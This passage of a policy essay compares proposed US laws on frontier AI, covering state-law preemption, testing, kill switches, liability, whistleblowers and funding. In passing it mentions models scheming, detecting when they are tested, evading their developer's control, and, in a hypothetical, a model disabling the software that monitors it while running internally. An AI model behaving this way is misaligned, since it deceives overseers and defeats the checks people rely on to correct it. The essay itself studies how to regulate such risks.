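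President Trump then tried to preempt state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the order instead told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy, and it threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" laws. Jung (2026), who works at the think tank TechFreedom, reports that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to carry out a list of tasks and that only the Justice Department met the deadline. Jung concludes that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise.

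Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a regulatory framework in June 2026. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors. In exchange, it would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but let them keep their laws on how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Colorado's rules on automated loan decisions would therefore have survived, but California's SB 53 probably would not have.

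DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would still override state laws on AI development.

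### A patchwork or no rules

Londono argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal framework must preempt state law because a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The cost is easy to exaggerate for frontier models, because California, New York and Illinois have broadly similar requirements that apply mostly to companies that can afford lawyers.

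A better argument is that California's rules on AI development can also affect Texans, who can't vote there. A lender can follow one set of rules in Colorado and another in Texas, but a developer trains a model once for the whole country, so the strictest state sets the rule for everyone. This is a good reason for Congress to regulate development and leave most uses to the states, as the June draft did.

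But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

If a law cancels state rules for three years from the day the president signs it, but the federal duties start 18 months after that, neither set of rules would apply for the first 18 months. Legislators could avoid this gap by letting each state rule stand until the federal duty that replaces it takes effect.

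Congress could also make the federal law a minimum standard and let states set stricter rules, but that would do little for a company that wants a single set of rules. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, proposes a different compromise, in which state attorneys general could help enforce one national standard so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". A state could then act against a company when the federal government did not, but it could not adopt a stricter rule.

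### Why nothing passed in September 2026

By September 2026, Congress had seen the summer's break-ins, Amodei's call to slow down, and public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee that summer, but as of 17 September none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to start testing models above a compute threshold. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the tests would look for signs of loss of control, use as a weapon and "scheming behavior". Within 360 days, Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight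 based on the results. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* points out that the options include licensing and even nationalisation.

The bill responds sensibly to the shortage of evidence by requiring measurements first and leaving the larger decision for later. It has not become law. If Congress had passed it by the end of 2025, testing would have had to start by 31 March 2026, a week before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The senators behind the bill wrote to congressional leaders that the hacking incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do.

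Part of the reason was the calendar. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action before a six-week recess that would end after the elections. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told Roll Call that he did not see a solution close to a vote, and several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch that week.

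The parties also wanted different laws. Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed a light-touch approach and any preemption tied to a weak federal standard. Trump opposed any new restrictions. Democrats also had a reason to wait, because they expected to gain seats in November and could then negotiate a stronger bill.

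This counts against the assumption that governments act once the evidence arrives, though the last few weeks before an election are a hard time to test it. Solender points out that Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns in the two years after the pandemic began to ease and rioters attacked the Capitol, but those laws took many months.

### What the elections changed

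Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. They released competing plans in October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) gave six principles, and on the same day a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

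The largest change so far is to preemption. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three main bills of early December and find that none overrides stronger state laws. They call this a remarkable shift.

After the elections, a bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the December bills are best read as opening offers for the next Congress.

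### Who is covered and what they must disclose

Given the arguments over timing, a workable framework has to produce evidence sooner, so that less harm occurs before anyone can respond. It also has to let officials act on that evidence without a new law, and be easy to correct if the early guesses are wrong.

Legislators first have to decide whom the law covers, using a trigger that does not go out of date. Compute thresholds go out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds a year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027, well below a 10^26 threshold. The June draft covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The July bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), also defines spending on AI development. A spending trigger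 should go out of date more slowly, because a company has to keep spending heavily to stay at the frontier.

The main objection is that any measure of size misses a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. An agency could add such a company by name after testing its model, or Congress could let the agency revise the definitions. Under the June draft, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would only have suggested updates to the definitions, according to the Cato Institute. Limiting an agency to suggestions is slower, but it prevents the agency from extending its own reach.

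The next requirement is a right to information about dangerous capabilities, incidents and internal use of models. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a bill that would make developers report dangerous capabilities. Legislators must also choose who receives the reports. Trahan and Obernolte would have let any state attorney general opt in to receive all the non-public material. Companies can fairly object that every extra copy may leak, and that a plan for protecting model weights could help a thief. Security plans could stay with one federal office while incident reports go to the states.

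### Testing and stopping a model

A regulatory framework would need someone other than the developer to test the model. The June draft required each large developer to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, he argued that "freezing" perfect rules in place will not work and that competing private verifiers can keep up with the technology.

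The objection is that verifiers will compete for the companies' business. A draft bill that Anthropic has given to members of Congress would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rules out a bonus for passing a model, but an evaluator that fails one may still lose next year's contract. A regulator could remove this incentive to be lenient by assigning evaluators itself and charging the developer a fee.

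The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, because there are only about five frontier labs. But government testers would need skills that few officials have.

Test results are of little use unless someone can block or withdraw a model. The most important choice is whether a company may release a model if the regulator has not acted. Suppose companies want to release 20 models in a year and the regulator can review only 15 on time. Requiring approval for every release would delay the other five, most of them probably harmless, while allowing release unless the regulator objects would let those five out without a review.

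Legislators also have to decide how much danger justifies blocking a model. Anthropic's draft bill would allow this only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A company spokesperson called these "sensible policies". *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

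The opposite fear is that officials will misuse a power that is easy to use. Bullock criticises the lack of due process in the June export controls on Anthropic's models. A statute could require written reasons, a time limit and a quick appeal to a court. These safeguards would protect companies better than a very high threshold for using the power.

### Lawsuits and whistleblowers

Liability makes developers pay for harm that regulators failed to prevent. It also gives a company a reason to act on dangers that only its own staff know about. Congress would have to decide whether victims must prove that a developer was careless, which is hard to prove when nobody has settled what careful AI development is. The SAFE AI Act, one of the December bills, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The attack on Hugging Face closely fits that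 description.

The main objection to relying on liability is that lawsuits come after the harm, and no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Liability is therefore a supplement to testing. Broad liability could also deter developers from releasing open models, as Zoe Lofgren warned in 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology says OpenAI's proposed federal framework includes liability only as a principle and leaves the difficult work of writing a standard to others.

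Employees often know about a problem before any regulator does. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people in October 2026, one of whom believed the company had done so because they put safety first. That is one side's account, but fear of dismissal is enough to keep others quiet. Legislators have to choose which employees to protect and what they may report. SB 53 protects mainly safety staff, while a wider rule would cover any engineer who reports a serious danger, even if it breaks no law. Companies object that employees could reveal trade secrets over a misunderstanding. Protecting reports to a designated office, rather than to the press, would address most of that concern.

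### Money and review dates

The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times its limit for 2026, plus fees from auditors and large developers, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. It would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. But authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have had to provide the money each year.

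Fees are a more reliable source of funding than annual budgets, but an agency that depends on them may avoid upsetting the companies that pay them. Congress could reduce that risk by setting the fee in law and charging it whether a model passes or fails. Underfunding the regulator can also hurt companies, because if each release needs approval and the agency has too few staff, a harmless product can wait for months.

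Finally, a framework needs dates on which legislators must reconsider it. The June draft gave CAISI's provisions a three-year expiry date, according to the Cato Institute. An expiry date makes a mistaken law easier to undo, because the law ends without a majority voting to repeal it. But a useful law may also lapse because Congress is deadlocked, which is a serious risk given that Congress has not passed a major frontier AI law.

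A law could make some provisions permanent and let others expire. A duty to report incidents can be permanent because it imposes little burden and becomes more useful as the records accumulate. A mistaken limit on releasing or training models would do much more harm, so any such limit should expire unless legislators renew it. The agency would publish an assessment some months before the renewal vote.

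### Rules that wait for a trigger

Congress could also put if-then commitments into law by passing a rule now that takes effect only after a model shows a particular capability or causes a particular kind of incident. Companies would bear little of the cost unless the danger appeared, and officials could then respond in days instead of starting to draft a law.

Most conditional rules need some preparation before their conditions are met. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is a simple example. It would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The order depends on an emergency, but the switch has to exist beforehand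 because a regulator cannot wait until an attack to demand a working shutdown procedure.

The weak point of a rule triggered by dangerous AI capabilities is that somebody must detect them. Suppose tests catch a dangerous capability 80% of the time, testers report 90% of what they catch, and officials act in time on 80% of reports. The rule then works in about 58% of cases (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8). If incident reports and whistleblowers reveal half of the dangers that tests miss, detection rises to 90% and the rule works about 65% of the time. Officials would still fail to act in time on a fifth of reports, because they are slow or fear a lawsuit.

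These invented figures may be too optimistic. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) describes frontier AI as exposing the limits of today's testing systems. Some models can detect testing, so a second test may miss the same danger as the first. A company may also keep its strongest model in-house, where a rule triggered by release would not require anyone to examine it.

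An incident is easier to detect than a capability because it usually has a victim. But waiting for an incident means accepting the first harm, and no publicly known AI break-in of 2026 would have met a threshold of a billion dollars in damage. Capability triggers give earlier warning but produce more false alarms. It makes sense for a worrying test result to trigger a short, renewable hold on one model, and for an incident to trigger wider duties on the whole industry.

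The law should also specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, the law could require the developer to keep extra safeguards in place until better tests rule out the danger. If the suspected fault is minor, the model could stay on sale while testing continues.

Warnings about detected threats also have to reach someone with authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes letting the head of a larger CAISI put urgent threats in the president's daily intelligence briefing and convene emergency meetings of national security officials. These powers would help most in the first hours of an emergency, before anyone has agreed which department is in charge.

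### The three December bills

The three main bills, the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act no longer has Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. It is the only bipartisan bill of the three, because Maloy is a Utah Republican. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

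The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues. Details of the SAFE AI Act come from *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

| Requirement | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Evaluation results | Evaluation results | Evaluation results, safety frameworks and incident reports |
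| Testing | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Safety standard | No binding federal standard | Approval needed before release | Binding federal standards |
| Power to block | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, plus emergency orders |
| Liability | No comparable new regime reported | No comparable new regime reported | For models' unintended actions against third parties |
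| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if CAISI imposes them |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill, mainly because it is the first to address pacing and recursive self-improvement directly. The bill would allow CAISI to require companies to limit the growth of capabilities and keep "meaningful human oversight" of research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. That is a lot of power for an agency, and the bill's value would depend on how CAISI used it. The MONITOR Act is simpler and would give a statutory basis to the government's current practice of informally approving releases.

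Their comparison does not cover triggers, whistleblowers, funding or review dates, and a bill that looks strong in the table could still fail on any of these. Funding is the clearest case. METR has six people inside Anthropic. If the government placed six evaluators at each of five companies, the thirty would cost $12 million a year, assuming $400,000 each for pay and overheads. That is more than CAISI's maximum budget for 2026, which also has to cover computing and writing standards.

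Another problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Trump signed it on 1 March 2027, most measures would start on 1 September 2028. A lot can change in that time. Eighteen months before December 2026, SB 53 was not yet law and Anthropic had not announced the model that alarmed Washington.

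Some delay is reasonable because a new regulator needs time to hire people and write standards that companies can follow. The EU set duties for high-risk AI before technical standards were ready and then had to postpone the duties. But large developers already publish safety frameworks, and reporting a break-in to an agency requires no new research. Congress could have both requirements take effect within weeks and leave the standards for later.

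### A failed test a week before release

Suppose that a week before a company plans to release a model, testers find that it can break into a copy of a hospital's network and disable the software that monitors it. The company disputes the result and wants to keep its release date. The bills differ most in what happens if officials do nothing that week.

| Law in force | If officials do nothing | How officials could stop the release |
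|---|---|---|
| No new federal law | The company may release the model | Export controls or persuasion |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The company may release the model | An order from the Commerce regulator |
| MONITOR Act, approval not yet given | The model stays off the market | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act, first 18 months | The company may release the model | An emergency order |
| SAFE AI Act, after 18 months | The model stays off the market until it meets the standard | Enforce the standard or block the release |

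Under the FRONTIER Act, there would be no binding federal safety standard for the company to have broken. Officials could use the failed test as evidence for an order, and would have a week to understand the result, hear the company's objections and decide whether to issue one. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would instead have to persuade the regulator. But if the regulator had approved the release before the test, officials would need the power to withdraw that approval.

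In the first 18 months of the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to use the emergency power, which Jacobs says is meant for a "serious and immediate danger". The company's lawyers would argue that breaking into a copy of a hospital network endangers nobody yet. After that period, the company would have to meet the federal standard first, and evaluators inside the company would probably have found the problem before the final week.

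Anthropic's draft would give the evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk, leaving the Commerce Department four days. Officials would then have to show that the model threatened more than 50 people or a billion dollars, which would be difficult if their only evidence came from a single simulated hospital.

The test might also be wrong, perhaps because the copied network lacked a defence that real hospitals have. An approval system would then delay a useful model, and the harm from the delay would grow with every week it took to arrange another test. A deadline for the retest and a right of appeal would limit that harm without letting the company release the model before the question was settled.

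The company could still use the model internally if its release were stopped. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act is reported to require testing before internal use. Without such a rule, the model could write code on the company's own servers during the weeks of delay, with access to the monitoring software it had just learned to disable.
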